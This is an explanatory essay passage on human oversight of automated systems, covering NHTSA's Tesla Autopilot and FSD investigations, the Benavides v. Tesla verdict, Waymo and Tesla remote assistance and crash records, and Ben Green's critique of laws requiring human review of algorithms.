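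For 109 of the frontal crashes, NHTSA could estimate how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, long enough for a car going 70 mph to travel more than 150 metres, and for at least ten seconds in 19 of those 59. These drivers generally had more time than Uber's safety driver would have had. But in the 135 incidents where NHTSA could establish the driver's response, 82 percent of drivers either did not brake or braked less than a second before the crash.

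The drivers had nevertheless met Tesla's requirements for showing they were engaged. For years the car checked for hands on the steering wheel by measuring small turning forces, which is easier than checking whether the driver is looking at the road. Some owners defeated the check by wedging an orange or a water bottle into the wheel, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. A driver who kept her hands on the wheel could also pass the check while thinking about something else.

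Autopilot also discouraged drivers from steering alongside it. If a driver tried to adjust the steering by hand, the wheel resisted at first and then the automatic steering switched off. Other manufacturers' systems that NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed helping. In 55 of the crashes that NHTSA analysed in more detail, Tesla drivers seem to have switched off the automatic steering while the cruise control kept the car moving, and, like the crew of the USS *John McCain*, not realised that they had control. In 43 of these cases, the car crashed less than five seconds later.

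NHTSA found that Tesla differed from other manufacturers in combining permissive driver assistance with weak monitoring. It also thought the name "Autopilot" might lead people to expect too much, whereas other companies used words such as "assist". In December 2023, Tesla recalled every model with Autopilot, about 2.03 million cars, for a software update meant to keep drivers more engaged. Tesla conceded in its filing that Autopilot's controls might, in some circumstances, be insufficient for a system that needs constant supervision.

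NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024 and immediately opened another into whether the update worked (Engadget, *NHTSA concludes Tesla Autopilot investigation after linking the system to 14 deaths*). The agency was concerned that cars with the update had still crashed, and that part of the remedy was optional and easy for drivers to reverse. Such a safeguard is least likely to help the most inattentive drivers, since they can leave it off.

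### Full Self-Driving under investigation

FSD can handle city streets and junctions as well as highways, so drivers may find it even easier to stop paying attention. NHTSA has been examining whether FSD gives them enough warning of situations it cannot handle. *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* reports that one investigation, into fog, glare, dust and other conditions that reduce the cameras' visibility, began in October 2024 after four crashes involving Teslas using FSD, one of which killed a pedestrian. Tesla's software is supposed to detect these conditions and alert the driver, but NHTSA found evidence of crashes in which the alert came too late. It also knew of incidents in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

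In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded this investigation to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million cars. Land Line's *Tesla 'self-driving' feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* explains that NHTSA takes this step when it has enough information to suggest that a safety problem may be real and significant. NHTSA has not found that FSD is defective, and the analysis is based on only nine crashes, although the agency suspects there have been more. Still, the analysis addresses a weakness in supervision that more careful drivers could not entirely fix, because a driver who can see fog may not know how much it has affected the cameras.

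In October 2025, NHTSA opened a second investigation, into reports that cars using FSD had run red lights or driven on the wrong side of the road. By December, NHTSA had 62 complaints. Ott reports in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* that many of the drivers in accidents said the car had given them no warning before it behaved erratically. NHTSA gave Tesla until 23 February 2026 to answer its questions.

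Crashes continued while these investigations were under way. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove into a closed section of freeway in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two officers in a parked patrol car. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* reports that the driver said he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Investigators had not confirmed that FSD was on, so the crash does not yet show that FSD missed the closure or that its monitoring failed to detect a sleeping driver.

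FSD's role can be hard to determine, even in a fatal crash. In November 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identified three fatal crashes for which federal records listed Autopilot or FSD as engaged, but parts of those records were redacted. *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (Campbell, 2026) reported that the NTSB had confirmed an override in another case. Confirming the override alone does not establish whether it caused the crash or the driver overrode FSD because the car was already about to crash.

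### The moral crumple zone

When a supervised car crashes, it is usually easy to find something the supervisor did wrong. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that people can therefore get too much of the blame for a failure. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person with limited control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. Elish's examples include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. She argues that accounts of both focused on the operators' mistakes and paid too little attention to the systems they were working with.

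In Matthias's responsibility gap, nobody can justly be held responsible, whereas Elish worries that the nearest person will be held responsible whether or not that is just.

The legal outcome in Tempe partly fits her description. In 2019, an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which had already reached a settlement with members of Herzberg's family. In 2020, a grand jury charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Nobody faced charges for reducing the crew from two people to one, leaving the camera recordings unwatched or programming the car to delay braking.

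But Vasquez had more control than the idea of a moral crumple zone suggests. The road was lit, nothing blocked her view, and the rule against phones was clear. Her job was largely to watch the road, and if she had, she would probably have prevented Herzberg's death or made the collision less severe, so it seems fair to hold her responsible. The stronger objection is that only she was held criminally responsible, even though Uber had made decisions that left Herzberg's safety dependent on one person's attention.

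A criminal court decides whether a particular defendant committed an offence, which may be hard to prove against a company whose employees each made a small part of a bad decision. The NTSB does not assign fault, and its "probable cause" is a conclusion about what needs to change to prevent another accident. A civil jury, however, can divide responsibility between a driver and a manufacturer, as one did in Florida in 2025.

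### Benavides v. Tesla

In April 2019, George McGee was driving home near Key Largo, Florida, with his Tesla Model S on Autopilot when he dropped his phone and looked down for it. "I ran the stop sign and hit the guy's car," he told police, according to Michigan Public's *A lawsuit against Tesla and its driver-assistance technology goes to trial* (2025). The car was parked, and Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, was standing next to it with her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

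McGee had done several things wrong. He was pressing the accelerator and going about 62 mph in a 45 mph zone, and he was using Autopilot on a road with stop signs, contrary to the instructions. Tesla argued that he alone was to blame. It had won an earlier trial over a fatal Autopilot crash in which the driver had been drinking, but this time the plaintiffs were not the driver or his family.

The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had made McGee's behaviour too easy. Tesla had designed Autopilot for divided highways with limited access, but drivers could turn it on elsewhere. If McGee ignored repeated warnings to pay attention, the car disabled Autopilot, which Tesla called a "strikeout". He could get it back by putting the car into park and then into drive. He had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car, including one on the day of the crash. One of the plaintiffs' experts said that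 a longer suspension would have prevented the crash. According to Quimbee, the plaintiffs also claimed that Autopilot should have alerted McGee or braked when it detected obstacles.

The strikeouts particularly weaken the argument that the driver alone was to blame, because they show that Tesla's own monitoring had repeatedly caught McGee being inattentive. Tesla's publicity also made the supervisor sound unnecessary. A 2016 video, which later turned out to be staged, said the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons".

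In August 2025, the jury assigned 67 percent of the responsibility to McGee and 33 percent to Tesla, as Hanson Bridgett reports. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. Tesla owed about $243 million. According to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*, this consisted of $19.5 million for Benavides's estate, $23.1 million for Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages. Because punitive damages made up more than four-fifths of the total, the size of the award is a poor guide to how the jury divided responsibility for the crash.

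Tesla asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to overturn the verdict, arguing that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers" (quoted in Stempel, 2026, *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash*). She refused in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2026, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*).

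Tesla then appealed to the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. Business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce supported Tesla and warned that the verdict could hold back new products (Kang, 2026, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*). The plaintiffs replied in September that the jury had heard enough evidence that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November, Tesla was still urging the court to throw out the verdict and blaming McGee's recklessness (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

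Tesla's argument has some force, because manufacturers that had to pay for every crash involving misuse of driver assistance might withdraw features that prevent more crashes than they cause. But the plaintiffs did not need to show that Tesla should have prevented all misuse. Tesla chose a design that required constant attention, and it could have limited where Autopilot worked or made drivers wait longer to use it again after a strikeout. McGee and Vasquez were both looking away when they should have been watching, but the Florida jury could hold Tesla partly responsible for relying on a driver like McGee. Dividing responsibility this way seems better than blaming only the driver, whatever the appeals court decides about the punitive damages.

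### Crashes that attentive drivers prevent

All these examples come from crashes, so they leave out most of the cases where human supervision worked. NHTSA found that most of the drivers it studied braked late or not at all, but drivers who braked in time would usually not have crashed, so they would not be in its sample. For example, if the cars made 1,000 dangerous mistakes and drivers corrected 950 of them, investigators would see only the 50 crashes. They might find that nearly every driver in those crashes had been inattentive, even though drivers overall caught 95 percent of the mistakes.

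There is some evidence that Uber's safety drivers prevented crashes. Uber's cars had travelled the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and its drivers said they routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks, whose movements the software was poorly equipped to predict. Uber's records for the previous year and a half list 37 other crashes and incidents with its system engaged, none of which involved hitting a pedestrian. In 33, another vehicle hit Uber's car. Safety drivers probably prevented some collisions with pedestrians, although many pedestrians may have waited for the car or crossed well ahead of it.

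Taking over can also cause a crash. In one of the 37 recorded incidents, a safety driver steered away from an oncoming vehicle that had entered her lane and hit a parked car. This may well have been the right decision, since a head-on collision could have been much worse. But the incident was recorded as a crash, and if she had avoided both vehicles, there would have been no crash to record.

Prevented crashes are hard to count because doing so requires knowing what the car would have done without the driver. If a driver brakes for a pedestrian, the car might have braked half a second later anyway. Uber asked its safety drivers to label each takeover as a response to a potential hazard or to odd but harmless behaviour by the car. These labels depended on the drivers' judgment, so a cautious driver would report more hazards than a confident one in the same car. Engineers can replay a takeover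 in simulation without the driver's input, but they have to guess how the pedestrian would have reacted.

Comparing crash rates avoids the need to judge each takeover, but the rates may not be comparable. According to NHTSA, Tesla usually counts only crashes that set off an airbag or similar device in its published rates, and only 18 percent of police-reported crashes involve an airbag. Comparing Tesla's figure with the rate of all police-reported crashes in other cars could make the other cars look more than five times as dangerous even if they were equally safe. NHTSA also found Autopilot crashes that were missing from Tesla's data, for instance because a car needs a mobile connection to send a report. Drivers may also use Autopilot mainly on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile to begin with.

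Even a fair comparison, matched for roads, weather and types of crash, would measure the driver and the system together. A low crash rate could mean that the system rarely makes dangerous mistakes or that drivers are good at catching them. To tell which, researchers would need to know how often drivers had to take over and what would have happened if they had not.

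## Do remote human helpers make driverless cars safer?

Some taxis now carry passengers without a safety driver, so nobody in the car has to watch the road for hours in case something goes wrong. But the companies that run these taxis still employ people to help the cars from a distance. Most provide remote assistance, sending information or advice to a car that keeps driving itself. A few do remote driving, directly controlling the car's steering and speed.

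### From the car's question to the human's reply

In February 2026, the US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote helpers work. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, compared its helpers to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, rejected Markey's comparison with aircraft dispatchers because they follow a flight from start to finish, whereas a Waymo agent deals with a car only when the car's software sends a request.

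According to Waymo's reply to Markey, the software sends a request when the situation is ambiguous and more context might help, even if it could confidently proceed without help. The request goes to an available agent who has passed a test for that kind of task. Tasks range from simple ones, such as checking whether the car is clean, to harder ones, such as suggesting a path around an obstacle. The newsletter Changing Lanes explains that the agent looks at the car's camera images and sensor data and sends back a fact or a suggestion, usually within seconds.

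The software keeps control of the car while a remote agent responds. Waymo says that in the vast majority of cases the software resolves the problem before the agent answers. If an answer arrives, the software checks it against the current situation and can reject it or wait before acting on it. In one of Waymo's videos, an agent suggests a route and the car waits for a cyclist to pass before taking it.

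Under Baum and Laux's test, the agent is in the loop only if the car cannot proceed until she answers. If it would have proceeded anyway, she has only given advice. She doesn't monitor the car, so she isn't on the loop either and avoids the problem of staying vigilant that Bainbridge described. But like any reviewer who sees only the cases a program refers to her, she can't correct mistakes the software makes with confidence.

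Remote helpers are too slow to prevent most collisions. On 23 January 2026, in Santa Monica, California, a nine-year-old girl hurried into the road from between two stopped vehicles, and an empty Waymo going 17 mph braked but hit her. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the remote agent, who was in Michigan, called 911 after the collision and later directed the car to the kerb. The girl reported minor injuries. Waymo says it did not design remote assistance to avoid collisions in real time.

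Remote driving depends much more on a fast connection, because the driver sees a slightly old picture and her commands take time to reach the car. Waymo reports a median delay of about 150 milliseconds in each direction for its American centres. At 35 mph, a car driven remotely over that connection would travel almost 5 metres during the two delays, not counting the driver's reaction time. At 2 mph, it would travel less than 30 centimetres.

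Tesla, which launched a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, allows remote driving as a last resort. Its operators can take control only when the car is going 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that lets an agent prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. The company said in February 2026 that nobody had used the tool outside training. Changing Lanes reports that the Chinese companies Baidu and WeRide also employ remote operators who can drive their cars.

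### Seventy agents for three thousand cars

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one agent for every 43 cars. Each week, the cars drove over four million miles and gave over 400,000 rides.

The website Human Progress argues that this ratio proves the software handles the vast majority of driving situations by itself. The figures do rule out people secretly driving the cars. Seventy agents working around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, or a little under two minutes per ride, and the fleet drives about ten miles for every ride. But two minutes is long enough for ten exchanges of ten seconds each, so the ratio doesn't show that the rides could do without the agents.

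Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven driverless-car companies how often their cars request help and how often the answer changes what a car does. All seven refused to say, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a March 2026 report by his office. Waymo called the figures trade secrets and argued that the raw number of requests did not matter for judging its software. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, said companies measure these figures differently, so a comparison could mislead people.

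This argument has some merit, because a company that programs its cars to ask whenever they are in doubt will have more requests than a company with reckless software that never asks. But that is a reason to publish more detail. Markey's second question, about how often the human's answer changes the car's plan, already avoids part of the problem because it leaves out requests that the software resolves by itself.

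The companies disclosed more about delays. The average one-way delays they reported ranged from about 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. May Mobility's worst case was 500 milliseconds, while Aurora and Tesla gave Markey neither an average nor a worst case. No federal standard limits the delay for remote assistance. Markey's office knew of no research that had established what delay makes remote assistance dangerous, but it cited research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote *driving* dangerous.

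Markey's office especially criticized Waymo, the only one of the seven with helpers abroad. About half of its helpers work in the Philippines, where the one-way delay is about 250 milliseconds. That is a tenth of a second longer than for helpers in the US, which probably matters little when the whole exchange takes several seconds and the car keeps control throughout.

The worry about qualifications is more serious. Waymo requires its agents in the Philippines to have a Philippine driving licence, but not an American one. A driver from Manila may interpret a scene correctly but not know when Texas law requires a car to stop. Waymo replies that it trains these agents in the road rules where its cars operate, retrains them every six months and leaves the most complex tasks to agents in the United States.

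In 2025, Waymo had the certification company TÜV SÜD audit its remote assistance. The auditors spent several days at one of Waymo's centres and confirmed that its practices followed the industry's guidelines. Such an audit can establish that agents receive the promised training and do not drive the cars. Waymo itself measures how often the agents' answers are right, but the public cannot learn this from the audit.

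### A wrong answer in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required drivers in both directions to stop. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) uses video to reconstruct what happened next, though its account is preliminary and may change.

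An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. Three cars then drove past the bus. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. A car behind the Waymo did the same, and nobody was hurt.

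The agent made the outcome worse, because the car was in the right place until she answered. This looks like a false override, in the terms used for the loan officer, although nobody outside Waymo knows whether the car would have stayed there if no one had answered.

Markey's office suggested that the agent might have lacked an American licence or seen an outdated picture. Neither seems likely, because she was working in Michigan, not the Philippines, and a delay of a fraction of a second would hardly matter when both vehicles had stopped and the signals were still on. The NTSB has not said what she saw on her screen or how long she looked at it.

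The software failed too, because it could not tell whether a bus in clear daylight had its signals on and then acted on the wrong answer. All seven companies had assured Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice. If an agent suggests a path that leads into a cyclist, the car's sensors can detect the cyclist. But if the software requests help because it cannot interpret the scene, it will have trouble detecting a wrong answer. A safer design might keep the car stopped until a second person agrees that it can go, since waiting for a school bus takes about a minute and passing one could kill a child.

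Waymo's cars had been passing stopped school buses for months before this. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025, after a video from Atlanta showed one driving around a bus. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, the Austin school district documented 19 violations, including one in which the car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more.

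On 10 December 2025, Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 cars because a software defect could make them pass a school bus after first slowing down or stopping. Waymo told NHTSA that it had finished updating the cars' software on 17 November. The Waymo on East Oltorf Street passed the bus eight weeks after that update.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, known as a recall query, into whether the update was adequate. The inquiry covers 2,895 cars. The agency said most of the incidents it had identified happened after the update, but Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that the total number is not public and that opening a query is not a finding. Waymo said it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

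Most of the incidents came after the update, but that could have happened even if the update had made them much rarer, because NHTSA's earlier investigation began only a month before the update was complete and remained open for almost a year afterwards. The later incidents do show that the update did not eliminate the problem. Waymo's lack of citations is also hard to interpret, because somebody has to see a violation before Waymo can be cited for it. Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, points out that most reports came from Austin because its school buses have enforcement cameras (Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*).

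NHTSA has not said how many of these incidents involved a remote agent. In any incident where the software passed a bus without asking an agent for help, better agents would have made no difference. The school district could act on those cases too, because its cameras recorded every passing car, whether or not it had asked for help. The district asked Waymo to stop operating while school buses were picking up and dropping off students. Waymo refused, according to Koopman.

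### More questions than people could answer

On 20 December 2025, a power cut left nearly a third of San Francisco without electricity and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's software treats a junction with dark traffic lights as one where every driver must stop and take turns, but it sometimes asked a remote human agent to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but admits that requests for confirmation came faster than agents could answer them and that the delays contributed to congestion.

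The average ratio of agents to cars is a poor guide to how long cars wait for help during a power cut. Cars normally need help with unrelated problems, such as an unusual road closure or a parked lorry, and their requests arrive at different times. A power cut causes hundreds of cars to need help with the same problem at once. As an invented example, suppose 70 agents can each answer two requests a minute, or 140 in total. If the cars send 200 a minute for ten minutes, 600 requests are waiting at the end, and a new one has to wait more than four minutes. A car that stands at a junction for that long can block the cars behind it, which may then need help too.

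In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith notes that pictures of the jams show some robotaxis blocking others. He suggests that companies may need to free particular cars first, which is difficult if their systems treat every request separately. He also considers two other explanations, that the cars might have lost their wireless connections or that the software might have rejected everything the agents suggested. Waymo's account supports the simpler explanation that it had too few agents for the number of requests, though it does not rule out the others.

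Smith also asks what a car does while it waits. Aurora says that if nobody answers, its truck will make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo says that its cars can find somewhere to pull over if they lose contact with their agents. In San Francisco, however, some appeared to stop at junctions and in traffic lanes. Smith says that if a car pauses in traffic where a human driver would not, it arguably belongs at Level 3, where a person must be ready to take over, rather than at Level 4, the level Waymo claims.

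Waymo paused its service that day and told its cars to pull over and park. It later began giving the cars more information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". It said it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and was now revising them for a larger one.

Waymo responded largely by making its cars rely on people less. This is sensible if the agents were nearly always confirming the software's correct decisions. But if they were also occasionally stopping a car from driving into cross traffic, fewer requests will reduce jams and increase danger. Waymo logs every exchange, so it presumably knows which is true, but it has not published the answer.

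### Tesla's remote drivers

When a robotaxi in Austin gets stuck or hesitates, a remote operator sometimes drives it instead of just giving it advice. In July 2025, a Tesla would not move, and the safety monitor in the car asked for help. A remote operator took control, accelerated, turned left, and drove it over the kerb and into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, another remote operator in Austin drove a Tesla into a construction site barricade at about 9 mph. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that both cars had a safety monitor behind the wheel and no passengers.

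In May 2026, a Tesla hit a tree stump in Houston while a remote operator was driving. According to *Crash mit Teslas Robotaxi* (2026), this was the first crash for which Tesla named a remote operator as the cause in its report to NHTSA. Two more followed in August. One car touched a parked SUV in Dallas at about 0.4 mph, and the other hit a dumpster in an Austin alley at about 1 mph. UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* counts five remote-control crashes among the 36 robotaxi incidents that Tesla had reported. The remote-control total was still five in late November, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026).

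The first two crashes show that adding another person does not necessarily make a driverless car safer. In July, the safety monitor could see the kerb and the fence directly, but had just handed the problem to someone who could see them only on a screen. Each may have expected the other to notice a mistake, although the published accounts don't establish this.

Whether five crashes is a lot depends on how often Tesla's remote operators have taken control, which Tesla does not disclose. Five bumps at walking or jogging speed in 10,000 takeovers would be a good record, especially since operators take over only when a car is already stuck somewhere awkward. If there were only 50 takeovers, they would have crashed in one out of ten. Tesla's speed limit for remote driving at least makes these mistakes less harmful, and it works whether or not the operator is paying attention.

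### Waymo's crash record

Like the crashes of supervised cars, these cases can't show how safe driverless cars are overall. Waymo publishes the largest comparison with human drivers. Its latest update covers more than 270 million miles without a driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The first two columns of figures below come from Waymo, and the last two are calculated from them.

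| Type of crash | Reduction compared with human drivers | Fewer crashes | Crashes expected from human drivers | Waymo's crashes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious injury or worse | 95% | 55 | About 58 | About 3 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 82% | 357 | About 435 | About 78 |
| Any injury | 82% | 841 | About 1,025 | About 185 |

The expected figures are Waymo's estimates of how many crashes average human drivers would have over the same distance in the areas where it operates. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault, so it doesn't have to decide whether its own car caused one. Its crash counts come from reports that companies must file with NHTSA, and anyone can download the data behind the comparison, according to its release notes (Waymo, 2025).

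Three serious crashes is a small enough number that luck could have lowered it. But if Waymo's true average over this distance were nine, it would have three or fewer only about 2 percent of the time, and nine would still be about 84 percent below the human figure. So luck alone can't explain the difference, provided the human benchmark is right. The category combines serious injuries with deaths, so it doesn't show how much Waymo reduces deaths specifically.

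A peer-reviewed study of an earlier 56 million miles found similar results. It reported 85 percent fewer suspected serious injuries and 92 percent fewer pedestrian crashes than with human drivers, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*. Peer reviewers can check the method but rarely the crashes, and the data still come from Waymo's reports. Waymo's later, larger totals aren't separate confirmations, because each includes the earlier miles.

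The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) examined crashes in Los Angeles County, using a database that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley had compiled from government data. Waymo reported 69 crashes there in 2024, 219 in 2025 and 186 in 2026 by early October, but it had also put many more cars on the road. More than 80 percent of the 2026 crashes caused no apparent injuries, and the Waymo was standing still in 82 of the 186. This supports Waymo's claim that most of its crashes are minor, but the newspaper did not calculate a rate for human drivers on the same streets.

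Experts told the newspaper that the existing data come from limited operating conditions. In November 2026, California regulators banned Waymo from the state's freeways after several incidents, and the company then stopped using freeways nationwide. One car had tried to get past a rolling roadblock, in which a police car weaves across all the lanes to slow the traffic behind it. Waymo also issued a recall over closed freeway lanes and junctions where police direct traffic (Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). A good record on city streets is weak evidence of how the cars will handle such situations.

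Koopman objects that Waymo keeps changing its software. If the trouble with school buses began with a new version in the autumn of 2025, millions of safe miles with older versions gave no warning of it. If the fault was there all along, Waymo either did not know about it or did not fix it. He estimates very roughly that Waymo's cars were perhaps ten times worse than human drivers at obeying school-bus laws. These violations hardly affect the crash figures because none had injured anyone when he wrote.

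A reader replied to Koopman that we should accept cars that do worse in a few rare situations if they prevent many more deaths and injuries overall. This is a good argument against taking all of Waymo's cars off the road, since going back to human drivers would probably mean more injuries. But keeping the cars away from school buses for an hour or two each day would give up only a small part of the benefit, so the argument is weak there. People have to choose whether the safety standard requires a car to be better than an average driver at everything or only overall.

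### How much credit belongs to the software?

Waymo describes these miles as "fully autonomous", but its agents were available during all of them. The record therefore reflects the combined work of the software, the agents, and the managers who decide where the cars may drive and when to stop the service. Nobody outside the company can say how a fleet without agents would have done.

The undisclosed rate could matter a great deal. Suppose agents had answered one request for every 100 miles, or only three or four an hour for each agent at February's staffing. Over 270 million miles, they would have given 2.7 million answers. If one answer in 50,000 had prevented a serious crash, the agents would have prevented 54 such crashes, almost the whole difference between Waymo and human drivers. But if they had answered one request for every 10,000 miles, they would have prevented about half a crash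 at the same success rate.

Still, the low crash rate is probably due mostly to the software. Many serious crashes develop within a second or two, before an agent could receive a request and respond. Agents mostly deal with slower problems, such as a blocked lane, where a wrong decision is more likely to cause a delay than a death.

But agents can also prevent a crash long before a collision is imminent, for example by telling a car that a road is closed. Access to help may also make the software safer indirectly, because the car can stop when a situation is unclear. Without help, it would have to proceed despite the uncertainty or risk staying stuck. Some answers will have made things worse, as in Austin. If harmful answers outnumbered useful ones, the software would be even safer than its record suggests, though this seems unlikely for trained people with time to look.

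If the software and the remote agents together injure far fewer people than human drivers do, a passenger choosing a taxi today is safer with them and may reasonably not care how much each contributes. A regulator needs to know how much each contributes when deciding whether a company may run more cars with the same number of agents.

Waymo says that its cars need help less often per mile as the software improves, and that it will adjust its staffing accordingly. It could support this by publishing how often an agent's answer changed what a car did and how often that answer was wrong. Its engineers could also simulate a sample of those situations without the answer to estimate how many would have ended in a crash. Until someone outside the company can check such figures, the past crash rate reliably predicts the crash rate of a fleet with fewer agents per car only if the agents had little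 effect on it.

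## Do laws that require human review protect people?

Nobody outside Waymo knows how often its remote agents give wrong answers. Governments usually don't know how often reviewers are wrong either, even when their laws require those reviewers in decisions about loans, welfare benefits, jobs and prison sentences. Green sorts the 41 policies in his survey into three groups by what they require of the human reviewer.

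| Approach | Number of policies | Example | What the person must do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Restrict "solely" automated decisions | 20 | The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Take some part in the decision, or reconsider it if someone asks |
| Preserve human discretion | 14 | Canada's directive that a person must make the final decision in high-impact federal cases | Be free to depart from the algorithm's output |
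| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | Washington State's law on government use of facial recognition | Examine the output properly, with the competence and authority to reject it |

Only 23 of the 41 documents are laws or bills. The others are official guidance and documents about risk-assessment tools in American courts and child welfare, so the numbers show how officials think about human oversight, not how many laws of each kind are in force.

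Green argues that people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies call for, and that because officials assume they can, the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty or unjust algorithms.

### Can people do what these policies require?

Restrictions on "solely" automated decisions have the most obvious weakness, because they don't apply when a person makes the final decision. In courts and child-welfare agencies, a person usually does so already. Elsewhere, an organisation can avoid the restriction by having an employee approve each output. Twelve of the policies also let people ask for human intervention after an automated decision. But many people won't know they can ask, and those who ask may wait a long time for a remedy.

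Policies that preserve discretion give reviewers real freedom to disagree with the algorithm, but Green argues that reviewers use it badly. He cites police officers in London who checked matches from a live facial recognition system and judged them correct three times as often as they were. He also cites American judges who frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants. The police example is convincing because the officers' judgments were compared with the matches' real accuracy. The judges' decisions are harder to assess, because a judge may have information that the score leaves out, and nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. The racial gap in the judges' overrides is more worrying than how often they override.

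Policies that require "meaningful" human input don't define the term, but Green finds three common requirements. The reviewer must be able to override the algorithm, understand how it works, and consider all the relevant information instead of relying on its output. He argues that people who can override an algorithm often do so wrongly, that explanations can increase their trust in bad recommendations, and that automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to check the output.

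Some regulators' guidance also suggests that reviewers who agree with the algorithm too often are not really reviewing. The rate of agreement is a poor test when the program is accurate. Suppose a program errs in 1 percent of cases and a regulator expects reviewers to override 10 percent of its recommendations. In 1,000 cases, reviewers would override 100 recommendations, of which at most 10 could be wrong. The other 90 or more overrides would make correct decisions wrong.

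The first step of the argument is a sound warning but too strong as a general rule. Green himself mentions the Allegheny County hotline workers, and the share of errors people caught in the experiments varied widely. A law could account for what helps reviewers succeed, such as having information that the machine lacks, but few of the surveyed policies address this.

### Does requiring a human make bad tools acceptable?

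Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly incorrect. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the companies behind the system also blamed its users. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. If an officer reviewed 100 matches, caught 90 percent of the errors and never rejected a correct match, she would accept 4 correct matches and about 10 wrong ones. About seven in ten of the people she investigated would have been wrongly identified, even though she had done better than almost any reviewer in the experiments.

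Green's other main example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges deciding sentences consider scores from COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court required each score to come with a list of warnings and relied on judges to use their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction in allowing scores but not letting them change sentences, since they can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences.

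This dilemma is slightly overstated, because a court can let a score influence some sentences without letting it decide any, as it might with a probation officer's report. But Green also cites experiments in which risk scores led people to give more weight to risk without realising it. If judges can't tell how much a score has influenced them, an appeals court can hardly check whether they kept its influence within limits.

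In these cases, officials used human review to defend tools with serious faults, but they might have kept the tools even if nobody had required or offered human review. Michigan ran MIDAS without it. The claim that human review policies lead governments to adopt bad algorithms is plausible, but Green supports it with examples rather than a comparison of places with and without such policies.

He adds that even perfect reviewers would make it harder to argue against tools that violate people's rights no matter how accurate the tools are. That is true, but any safeguard, including better software, would have the same effect. If a use of facial recognition is wrong in principle, the government should ban it, however good the review is.

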